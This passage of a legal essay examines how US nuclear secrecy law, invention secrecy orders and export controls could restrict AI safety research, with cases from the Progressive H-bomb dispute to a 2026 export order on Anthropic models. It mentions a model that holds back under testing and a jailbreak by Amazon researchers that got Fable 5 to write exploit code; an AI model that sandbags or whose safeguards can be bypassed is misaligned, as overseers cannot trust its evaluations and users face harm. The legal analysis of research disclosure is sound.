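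According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the government offered to rewrite the article without the Restricted Data, but the magazine refused. On 9 March Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin temporarily blocked publication. He replaced that order with a preliminary injunction on 28 March and gave his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979).

The magazine argued that Morland had used only public information, which other countries could find as easily as he did. Expert statements in *The United States vs. The Progressive* identified eleven lines of the manuscript as the basic "secret", and suggested that many competent scientists could infer it from public documents. The government replied that the article contained a core of information that nobody had published. It also argued that public facts could become secret in combination, because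 the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Bethe, whose own article the Commission had censored in 1950, gave evidence for the government. He did not believe that scientists outside the weapons programme knew the design ideas in the manuscript.

The article contained concepts that Warren could not find in the public realm. He added that Morland had needed skill to recognise which public facts mattered. The judge doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry, but he thought it could save a medium-sized country from "blind alleys". To show how much one missing idea can matter, he described French physicists in the late 1930s who overlooked an elementary point about chain reactions for about a year. He accepted that other countries might get the bomb eventually but still thought delaying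 them was worthwhile.

Warren held that "communicates" in the Act includes publishing in a magazine, and that the defendants had reason to believe that publication would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. He then compared two possible mistakes: wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The problem is that this comparison favours the government whenever officials can describe a large enough catastrophe, even an unlikely one. A later section covers whether the Constitution allows such prior restraints.

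The injunction made it hard to argue about the case in public. Erwin Knoll, editor of *The Progressive*, told MPR (1979) that he could neither discuss the article's contents nor confirm or deny what others had published. Meanwhile, the *Milwaukee Sentinel* had sent a reporter into public libraries. The ban lasted six months and nineteen days. Other newspapers then published the information and the government gave up, according to Middle Tennessee State University's case summary, *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The magazine ran the article in November 1979.

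Because the case ended there, no appeals court ruled on whether the injunction was lawful, and Warren's opinion does not bind other courts. The Federation of American Scientists had urged both sides to settle out of court. It told Warren that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA.

### Could a model's output be Restricted Data?

Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson, both at Princeton, apply Warren's reasoning to AI. Morland combined public facts into something the government considered secret, and a language model can do the same with far more facts. They argue that if a model gives a user instructions for building a nuclear bomb, the answer may be Restricted Data, and there is a high chance that a court would find a violation of the Act even if every source was public. For models whose weights anyone can download, they argue that if training has embedded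 nuclear information in the weights in a form the public can retrieve, the weights themselves, or at least the part responsible, may be secret from that moment. A company that keeps its weights private can filter what the model tells users, so perhaps only the outputs would be secret.

The argument about outputs is fairly strong. The Act applies regardless of who or what produced the data, and the Energy Department presumes that detailed weapon designs are Restricted Data. However, models also produce false information, and a design that doesn't work is unlikely to cause undue risk. An uncleared researcher usually cannot tell a working design from a plausible mistake. Asking an expert in public won't help, because the Code of Federal Regulations forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature.

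The case for treating a model's weights as Restricted Data is weaker. The communication offence covers any document, instrument or information "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data, and a file of weights might fit that description. But a model may have learned only ordinary physics and work out the design when someone asks, much as Phillips did. Its weights then contain public science and the ability to use it. If that were enough to make them Restricted Data, the same reasoning would apply to a competent physicist's knowledge and skill. Warren did count the skill of combining facts in favour of secrecy, but he was ruling on a finished manuscript, not on Morland's ability to write another one.

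Proving intent would be harder than Zhang and Henderson allow. They point out that Warren treated "reason to believe" as more or less settled once he had found the article dangerous. A prosecutor could also quote developers' public warnings about nuclear risks, such as Anthropic's October 2024 statement that it believed models were substantially closer to posing real risks in areas that include nuclear weapons. But Warren was deciding on a preliminary injunction, which required the government to show only a reasonable likelihood of winning, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Morland and his editors also knew exactly what they were about to print. A developer usually knows only that some answer to some user might one day be dangerous, which falls short of having reason to believe that particular data *will* help a foreign nation.

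The developer's position would be much worse if it released the model unchanged after testers had shown it a specific dangerous answer. This could discourage companies from testing at all, since a company that doesn't test has less reason to believe its model gives dangerous answers.

Liability also depends on who communicates the information. The Act's offences apply to persons, and the U.S. Code counts individuals, companies, institutions and governments as persons, but not software. When someone uses a model on a company's servers, the company sends the answer, so it is the most likely defendant even though none of its staff saw the text. When someone runs downloaded weights, the user's computer generates the answer and nobody sends it. The developer has at most communicated the weights, perhaps months earlier. The user has created what may be Restricted Data, which is not a crime, but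 putting the transcript in a paper would carry the same kind of risk that *The Progressive* took.

Zhang and Henderson cite no case in which the government has treated a model or its output as Restricted Data. They want the government to publish thresholds and guidance because smaller developers, unlike large laboratories, often can't talk to officials privately. They also question whether restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets.

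### What nuclear testers have published

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, gives some idea of what developers can publish in practice. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that the NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether the model would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The company did not disclose the findings, citing their sensitivity, but said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

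The work produced a safeguard in August 2025, and Anthropic did publish its details. The NNSA listed signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, and Anthropic used the list and artificial examples to train a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, the classifier was 96% accurate in tests, catching 94.8% of the harmful conversations and raising no false alarms. Anthropic had begun using it on some of Claude's traffic and planned to share the approach with other companies.

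These numbers contain no information about how to build a bomb, but they also give outsiders little to check. If they all come from one test, about three-quarters of its conversations were harmful, since missing 5.2% of those would produce roughly the 4% overall error. Real users are overwhelmingly harmless, so the rate of false alarms matters much more in practice than in the test. If the test had included 100 harmless conversations, zero false alarms would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or 30,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. Outsiders also cannot tell from these figures how much knowledge of nuclear weapons Claude 3 Sonnet had, or whether later models have more.

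### What secrecy did to nuclear research and safety

Most evidence on how nuclear secrecy affected research and safety comes from individual episodes. During the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, officials told each person only what their own task required. Quist reports that this *compartmentalisation* significantly delayed the work in at least one instance. It also allegedly nearly caused an accidental chain reaction at the Y-12 uranium separation plant in Oak Ridge.

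The same history contains an argument for accepting some secrecy. Civilian scientists had imposed compartmentalisation on themselves before the army took over the project, partly to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets. The secretary of their research council later said such rigid rules had been unnecessary, but thought they had probably made the services more willing to share classified information early on. AI researchers who want access to unreleased models or secret test questions may similarly have to accept some secrecy in return.

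The Commission harmed outside research more directly when it asked the four centrifuge companies to stop their work. The harm is hard to estimate because nobody knows what they would have found. But the 1954 Act led officials to release a great deal of nuclear information, so Restricted Data has not always remained secret.

The Code of Federal Regulations forbids officials to use Restricted Data status to delay the release of information that bears "solely" on the environment or on public or worker health and safety. A report on an accident inside a weapon component may not qualify, because it may be impossible to write without describing the component. In 1980 Congress separately restricted *Safeguards Information*, which covers detailed security measures at commercial nuclear plants even though it is unclassified. Congress considered requiring officials to show that disclosure was "likely"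 to do significant harm, meaning a better than even chance, but settled for a reasonable expectation of harm. A researcher who finds a weakness in a plant's physical security may therefore be unable to publish it, although nothing about it is a nuclear secret.

### The rule applied to the invented case

None of the three findings from the two-week visit is Restricted Data. The model's tendency to hold back, the method that revealed it and the score of 55 concern hacking and behaviour under test, which the Act does not cover. This is true regardless of how alarming the score is, who paid for the visit or what the researcher signed.

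That could change if the exercises included nuclear content. Suppose one of the 100 involved the control software of a uranium enrichment plant, and the model, while solving it, correctly described a critical step in the enrichment process. The department presumes that such details are Restricted Data, so the researcher should not publish that transcript or send it to a colleague. The researcher could still report that the model solved 55 exercises and held back in the ordinary test, since neither statement reveals anything about enrichment. The researcher could also publish part (b) after removing the nuclear exercise from the examples.

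## Secrecy orders on patent applications

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can forbid an inventor to disclose an invention described in a patent application, even if the inventor has never received government funding. Applying for a patent brings an invention under the Act. Most alignment researchers publish papers and never apply for patents, so the Act rarely affects them, but a university or developer that applies to patent a testing method could unexpectedly receive a secrecy order.

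A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time in return for explaining the invention well enough for others in the field to make it. Because a foreign military would also want to read that explanation, Congress let officials withhold patents during the First World War and again during the Second. Nestor (2026) explains in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that Congress made the power permanent because the coming peace treaty with Japan would have ended the wartime orders and released the patents.

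### From filing to order

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screens every application against a list of sensitive technologies, including provisional applications, which are cheap preliminary filings that secure a filing date. The current list is secret, so an AI company cannot check whether it covers software that finds security holes. The Federation of American Scientists obtained the 1971 edition through a freedom of information request, but requests for newer editions have produced almost entirely redacted pages. The 1971 list includes chemical warfare agents, and Nestor also found solar photovoltaic generators and inflatable boats on it.

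When an application matches the list, USPTO sends it to a defence agency such as the Navy, the NSA or the Department of Energy. If the agency concludes that disclosure would be detrimental to national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order. When the government has a property interest in the invention, the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* sets a looser test, under which the agency's head need only believe that disclosure "might" be detrimental. Federal research grants usually give the government a licence to use the resulting inventions, so the looser test could apply to a university's grant-funded work.

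The USPTO normally publishes patent applications 18 months after filing. According to the USPTO, an application under security review stays unpublished for at least six months from filing or three months from its referral to a defence agency, whichever is later. The review therefore seldom delays publication unless it results in a secrecy order.

USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes three types of order:

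- Type 1 lets the applicant use the technical data widely but forbids any publication or disclosure that would amount to an unlawful export.
- Type 2 covers applications that contain classified information, which the applicant must handle like any other classified material.
- Type 3, the general order, covers everything else, including orders that agencies outside the Defense Department request.

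A research group under a Type 1 order could probably keep working with American colleagues, but it could not post the method on a public website. Under a general order, its members would need permission even to explain the method to someone new to the group.

### What an order forbids

An order covers the invention itself as well as the application, so a conference talk or a public code repository can violate it. The standard wording forbids disclosure to anyone, including the applicant's own employees, who did not know of the invention before the date of the order. Applicants can ask for a permit to tell particular people.

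*Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, a guide by the law firm Sierra IP Law, describes the penalties for violating a secrecy order. A person who knows of the order and wilfully discloses the invention without permission can be imprisoned for up to two years, fined up to $10,000, or both. The Commissioner can also treat the invention as abandoned, and the owner then loses the patent and any claim to compensation.

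Filing for a foreign patent in breach of an order has the same consequences. Even without an order, someone who made an invention in the United States needs a licence to file abroad in the first six months after filing there. The USPTO treats the US application as a request for that licence, so most applicants don't have to apply for one separately.

Britain has a similar power under its Patents Act 1977, which could matter for methods from joint tests with the British institute. Withdrawing a patent application does not end a British secrecy direction, according to Mondaq's *The Patent You Can Never Publish*.

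### Renewal, appeal and compensation

A peacetime order lasts one year, but the agency can renew it each year, indefinitely, by stating that the national interest still requires secrecy. Orders last longer during a war or a declared national emergency. President Truman's 1950 emergency declaration kept them in force without yearly renewal until 1979.

Renewals can keep a secrecy order in force for decades. *Invention Secrecy Orders Reach a 20 Year High* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that Gerald Ross filed for a patent on a way to defeat radar jamming in October 1977 and received it in June 2014. Examiners keep working on an application under an order, but once they find that it deserves a patent, they stop and the applicant waits until the order ends.

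An applicant can petition USPTO to change or lift a secrecy order. USPTO forwards the petition for decision to the appropriate defence agency, which is usually the one that wanted the order. If the petition is refused, the applicant can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Nestor thinks success is unlikely, because the applicant may not know why the agency objected and so cannot respond.

The Act provides compensation for harm caused by secrecy and for any government use of the invention. Applicants can claim it only after the USPTO tells them that, apart from the order, the patent is ready to grant. If the agency and the applicant cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the applicant can sue for the rest.

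Inventors struggle to prove a loss when they were not allowed to show the invention to customers or investors. In *Constant v. United States* (1980), the court accepted that lost financing and lost licensing deals could support a claim, but the inventor got nothing after a trial because the evidence of damages was too speculative. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the Air Force in 2014 and settled for $63,000 the next year, according to FAS's *Invention Secrecy*. A House committee had concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real".

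### How many orders there are

The latest official figures are in FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces USPTO data by fiscal year (each ends on 30 September).

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
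| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

The figures for 2025 are less reliable: 6,543 orders in force, 102 new, 30 rescinded and 18 on private inventors. They come from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an anonymous web essay whose stated date is earlier than its data. A video on patents, *Your patent sucks*, gives the same numbers for orders in force and private inventors. The figures are probably right, since 6,471 plus 102 minus 30 is 6,543.

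Agencies issued 674 secrecy orders in the five years to 2024 and lifted 81. In 2024 they lifted 40 of the 6,155 in force at the start of the year, or about 0.6%. Agencies can reconsider each order when it comes up for yearly renewal, but they renew nearly all of them.

The 2024 increase came mainly from the Navy (168 new orders, up from 55) and the Air Force (113, up from 43). New Type 2 orders on classified material rose from 8 to 94. The table includes no reason for the increase. The new figures also make older descriptions of the programme look out of date. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reported that about 50 of the 600,000 applications filed each year result in a secrecy order, or one in 12,000. With 356 orders, the rate is still tiny, at about one in 1,700.

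Secrecy orders on private people and companies whose inventions involved no government support or property interest are called "John Doe" orders (FAS, 2013). There were 76 in the five years to 2024, about 11% of all new orders. The yearly number varies too much to show a trend, and FAS (2018) counted 43 in 2018 alone. These orders are the most open to constitutional challenge because they stop private citizens from speaking, but FAS knew of no such court challenge as of 2013.

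No secrecy order on an AI or machine-learning invention is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because USPTO does not break the orders down by technology and the people under an order generally can't talk about the invention. Hundreds of new orders come from the Navy and Air Force, and it would be surprising if none involved machine learning for radar, sonar or targeting. An order on a method for testing language models seems much less likely, since the NSA, which now decides which models count as "covered" under Executive Order 14409, sponsored only two of the 674 orders.

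The Act also requires harm to national security, so commercial value alone is not a ground for an order. In 2012, the USPTO asked the public whether the government should also hold back patents of great economic importance, but Congress has not changed the test.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite the Act as a precedent for their plan to restrict some AI research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists it among possible precedents for protecting "algorithmic secrets", the techniques that let a developer train a powerful model with fewer resources. As it stands, the Act would be poorly suited to protecting them, because a company that wants to keep a training technique from its rivals won't describe it in a patent application.

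### The cipher device and the voice scrambler

The two best-known secrecy orders on civilian computing research date from April 1978, and the NSA requested both. By then, academics and hobbyists had begun to do serious work on encryption, a subject that almost only governments had studied before.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a cipher device. He received a secrecy order that gave no reasons and threatened him with prison if he discussed his work. The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly and took the matter to officials in Washington. The government lifted the order in June, about two months after issuing it.

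The other order covered a patent application filed in October 1977 by a group of Seattle inventors led by Carl Nicolai. Their invention, the Phasorphone, was a cheap scrambler to keep telephone and radio conversations private. They had no university to support them, but they too went to the press and asked politicians for help. The order lasted until October 1978.

Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later attributed the Davida order to a bureaucratic error, since the material was already in the open literature. He described the Nicolai order as a well-meant attempt to maintain a limit that the technology had already passed.

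No court had to rule on either order. The inventors won by protesting publicly, which was possible because they could tell reporters that an order existed even though they could not describe the invention. Public protest would probably work for a well-connected AI laboratory today, but it is less clear that it would work for a graduate student. Officials later relied mainly on export rules to restrict cryptography.

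### Did secrecy slow later invention?

Economists have used secrecy orders to measure what happens when the government hides an invention. The largest study, *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022), covers the Second World War, when the USPTO put more than 11,000 patent applications under secrecy orders, then lifted the orders en masse when the war ended. Affected firms shifted their later patenting away from the technology classes in which they had received orders, and the effect lasted until at least 1960, some fifteen years after the secrecy ended.

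The shift was particularly strong among firms that had taken no part in the wartime research effort, according to a summary on the economics site VoxEU. Those firms had no military contracts to make up for the lost patents. Patents kept secret for a long time were also less likely to be cited by later ones, and firms had to wait to sell products based on the secret patents.

Most of the orders ended together, so the length of secrecy depended largely on when the firm had filed. This makes the evidence better than most. If officials had instead lifted each order when the invention stopped being important, the inventions that stayed secret longest would have differed from the rest in ways that also affect citations.

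Gross also found that the policy worked as intended. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents seldom appeared in other patents or in the wider literature until after the war. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the patent orders, though, because military contracts and wartime censorship were hiding many of the same technologies.

Gaétan de Rassenfosse, Gabriele Pellegrino and Emilio Raiteri studied orders under the 1951 Act in *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (2023) by matching patents that had been under an order with similar patents that had not. They counted how many later patents cited each one, and used the wording of later patents to look for related inventions that did not cite it. Secret inventions had far fewer successors by both measures. The gap persisted after the orders ended, which they interpret as a lost generation of inventions.

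Matching is a weaker method than Gross's use of a mass release, because defence agencies choose which inventions to keep secret. An anti-jamming device may have fewer civilian successors than an ordinary radio patent in the same class, whether or not it is kept secret. The study also covers only orders that agencies eventually lifted, because researchers cannot see applications still under an order. If agencies lift the least sensitive orders first, the thousands that remain could have had larger or smaller effects than those studied.

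Both studies measure patents, so they provide limited evidence about science that nobody patents. A firm that loses a patent loses its expected profit, which is a good reason to move to another field. A university scientist who cannot publish loses credit and perhaps a job, and might react more strongly or just work on something else for a year. Patent citations are also a poor guide to how scientists learn from each other, which they do mostly through papers, code and conversation. Still, de Rassenfosse and his colleagues' result makes it hard to argue that other people will quickly rediscover whatever the government hides. The result is also relevant to alignment work, though the comparison is loose.

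### A patent on the detection method

In the hypothetical case, the Act does not apply to any of the three findings as long as nobody files for a patent, so the researcher can publish them, subject to the other rules.

Suppose instead that the university thinks part (b), the method for catching a model that holds back, could be worth money. Like many universities, it might file a provisional patent application shortly before the paper comes out, and the USPTO would screen it. If a defence agency objected, the method would become secret even if the university had paid for all the work.

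The university might also get nothing in return. American courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, and an examiner could well decide that comparing two sets of test scores is one. The security screening comes before that decision, so the university could end up with a method it may not publish, no patent, and no compensation, because the right to compensation starts only when a patent is ready to be granted.

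Nobody can patent part (a), the observation that the model holds back, or part (c), the score, but the secrecy order could still cover them if the university put them in the application. The scores of 30 and 55 are the obvious evidence that the method works, and the order's ban on disclosure includes material information about the invention. A careful patent lawyer would demonstrate the method on an older public model and leave the unreleased model out of the application.

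The simplest protection against a secrecy order is to publish the method before applying for a patent, which leaves very little for an order to hide. American law gives inventors a year after their own publication to apply, although publishing early forfeits patent rights in many other countries. Nestor regards this grace period as a gap in the Act and wants Congress to narrow it for inventions that pose a security risk, and to give inventors better notice of which inventions those are.

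However, the researcher may not control the timing. If the developer's staff helped devise the method, the company could file its own application before the paper is ready. A secrecy order on that application would also restrict the researcher once they learned of the order.

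## Export controls and the exemption for open research

The export rules that officials later used against cryptography cover knowledge as well as goods. A researcher can break them by emailing a file abroad or by explaining a technique to a foreign student at the same university. Most university research is exempt because the researchers are free to publish it. A researcher can lose the exemption by signing an agreement that limits publication.

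### When an explanation counts as an export

The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They deal with "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The State Department has separate rules for weapons and military technology. Besides goods and software, the EAR cover *technology*, meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item. This information can be written, as in a blueprint, or spoken in conversation.

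A *deemed export* is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's country. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001) lists ways this can happen, including talking to a foreign national or letting one look at equipment. Permanent residents and people with refugee status or asylum don't count as foreign nationals under this rule.

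Information can be subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) without needing a licence. The Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled items, and information that matches no entry can be shared with most people in most countries without a licence. A university has to decide for itself whether an entry applies, though it can ask the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a ruling. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

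Few export-control entries come close to covering a finding about a language model. The Biden administration added one for the weights of advanced models in January 2025, but the Trump administration never enforced it. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). For hacking results, the nearest entry covers technology for developing "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to extract data or run an attacker's commands. The entry exempts information shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. It would not cover a table of scores, but it might cover a transcript in which a model explains how to turn a flaw into a working attack.

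### Published information and fundamental research

Information that is already public is outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), except for some encryption software. The 2018 text of the Code of Federal Regulations also excludes an unpublished manuscript that an author sends to researchers doing fundamental research or to the organisers of an open conference, provided the author intends it to become public.

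The *fundamental research exclusion* protects work before it reaches that stage. Under BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the EAR do not apply to the results of research in science, engineering or mathematics if researchers in the field ordinarily publish such results and share them widely, and if those doing the work have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A laboratory that meets both conditions can discuss its unpublished results with a foreign student without considering the control list.

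The policy behind the exclusion dates from the Cold War. In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring military technology from open universities. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1982 that universities accounted for little of the loss. In September 1985, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, which said that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Agencies were to classify federally funded fundamental research if national security required control of it.

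The directive therefore rejects restrictions on unclassified research, except those that a statute provides, and Congress has passed export control statutes. The directive is also only a president's instruction to agencies, which a later president can withdraw. A researcher accused of an illegal export would have to rely on the regulation instead.

### How an access agreement can end the exclusion

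BIS treats research as intended for publication only "to the extent that the researchers are free to publish". The terms of an access agreement can therefore determine whether the EAR apply to a finding.

| Term the researchers accept | Effect on the exclusion |
|---|---|
| A sponsor reads the draft only to catch confidential information that it supplied | None |
| The researchers delay a paper briefly to protect patent rights | None |
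| An agency reminds them that it may classify results | None |
| An agency that funds the work may refuse permission to publish | Lost until the agency gives permission |
| An agency that funds the work bars foreign nationals from taking part | Lost until the researchers have met the condition and are free to publish |
| A company may veto publication of certain findings | Lost for those findings until the veto ends |

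LBNL, the national laboratory at Berkeley, tells its staff more simply that a project loses the exclusion if a sponsor or the government must approve publication, or if the team has accepted limits based on citizenship. However, BIS lets scientists who work for a federal agency go through their agency's own review system without losing the exclusion. A CAISI employee may therefore keep the exclusion under a review that would make a visiting academic lose it.

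BIS allows "a sponsor" to check a draft for its own secrets, but a developer that supplies a model and no money might not count as one. The exclusion for open research also covers only what the research produces. If a developer gives a researcher unpublished source code, the researcher can't treat that code as open research just because a paper will follow.

Research usually loses the exclusion only until the restrictions expire or are lifted. But a team does most of its work during those months, and many doctoral students in American computer science departments are foreign nationals. Their supervisor would have to check every conversation with them about the restricted results against the control list.

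The rule is also awkward for researchers who voluntarily withhold details, because once they decide to restrict some results, BIS treats any technology in those results as subject to the EAR. For example, a researcher might find a dangerous jailbreak, leave the working prompt out of the paper and send it privately to a colleague in Toronto who will check the result. Sending the prompt could require a licence if it matched an entry on the control list, even though publishing it for everyone would not.

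### The directive and the exclusion in 2026

The directive and the exclusion both appear to stand unchanged. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* described the directive in 2026 as "still-current", and BIS's text of the exclusion dates from June 2016. The November 2026 rule concerns advanced chips and the data centres that use them.

The pressure on open research has so far come mostly through funding. A memorandum from the last week of President Trump's first term led agencies to ask universities for more information and to require research security programmes. A bill introduced in September 2025 would deny federal money for fundamental research with Chinese institutions that support national defence. Congress also considered, but did not enact, a requirement that universities track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they leave.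 These measures affect whom scientists may work with more than what they may publish, but a university that fears losing its grants could easily restrict both.

### Bernstein and the encryption rules

In the early 1990s the State Department controlled encryption software as a munition, under the same rules as missiles. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the method. He asked the department in 1992 whether he needed a licence. The department said he needed one for both the paper and the code, but dropped the requirement for the paper after he sued in 1995.

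In *Bernstein v. Department of State*, the federal judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech. In December she held that the licensing scheme for encryption exports was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it takes place. The scheme set officials no firm deadline and gave applicants no prompt way to challenge a decision in court. By then President Clinton had ordered that control of civilian encryption exports move to the Commerce Department, whose new rules let people export source code in a printed book but required a licence for the same code in electronic form. Patel ruled against those rules too, in 1997.

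An appeals panel agreed with her, two to one, in May 1999. The court then decided to rehear the case before more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. In January 2000, before any rehearing, the government relaxed the rules so that people could put encryption source code online if they notified officials. Bernstein continued his challenge, and a judge dismissed it in 2003 without deciding whether the revised rules were constitutional.

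The case left no binding appellate ruling against export licences for publication, although people often cite it as having freed cryptography. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code and sent that case back to the trial court to consider the new rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, certain published encryption software is still subject to the EAR unless its source code is publicly available and meets further conditions.

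The encryption dispute is a good precedent for a researcher who wants to publish a testing method as code. It is less helpful for someone who wants to publish model weights, because nobody can learn an idea by reading a file of weights, as a programmer can by reading Snuffle, the encryption program in that dispute. A court might still protect the weights, but it would need a different argument.

### The H5N1 manuscripts

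In 2011 two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led the work at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both projects. More than half of people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, though the true death rate was probably lower because mild cases go uncounted.

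The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended in December 2011 that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The recommendation wasn't binding. The journals were willing to wait if the government found a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them, but officials didn't find a workable one. After the authors revised the papers and provided new information, the board reversed itself in March 2012, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers were published with their methods.

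Redaction would have raised an export problem in the United States as well. The withheld details would no longer have been intended for publication, so sending them to a flu laboratory in Indonesia or Vietnam, where the virus was killing people, might have required a licence.

The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to *Science*, because the European Union's dual-use rules cover dangerous viruses and related technology. He objected but applied, and received the licence in April 2012. His institution still challenged the requirement in court. In 2013 a Dutch court sided with the government, ruling that the research had a practical aim and was therefore not "basic scientific research", which the European rules exempt. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether scientists need such licences.

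The American exclusion depends mainly on whether researchers are free to publish, while the European exemption depends on why they did the research. A European alignment researcher might not qualify for the exemption under the court's 2013 reasoning, since most work on making AI models safer has an obvious practical aim. Even then, the researcher would need a licence only if the work had produced something on the European control list.

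### The restrictions on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a licence before any export, including a deemed export, of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

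The restriction covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. The administration believed the company had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department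 greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, but it named the models it had compared, and others could test some of them.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He left the restriction on Fable 5 in place, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff needed a licence to use Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned the next day.

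BIS used an "is informed" letter, which can tell one company that it needs a licence for something the control list does not cover. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown identified two legal grounds for the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is an EAR rule on items at risk of diversion to the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. According to the firm, a worldwide requirement on those grounds was unprecedented.

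The letter also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although the model never left Anthropic's servers. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if nobody transfers the technology or source code behind it. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. The chip rule of November 2026 regulates remote access indirectly, by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies. That fits the older view of remote access but does not rule out another letter like Lutnick's.

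In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process set out in the 2018 Act. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. Now that the controls have been lifted, a court may have little reason to decide whether they were lawful.

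### What happened to outside testers

Lutnick's letters restricted access to the models but not findings about them. The Amazon researchers could still have published their report if their employer allowed it. But for about eighteen days, nobody outside Anthropic could run new tests on Fable 5 in the ordinary way, including anyone who wanted to check the company's claim that the reported bypass was minor. It is unclear how many studies this interrupted.

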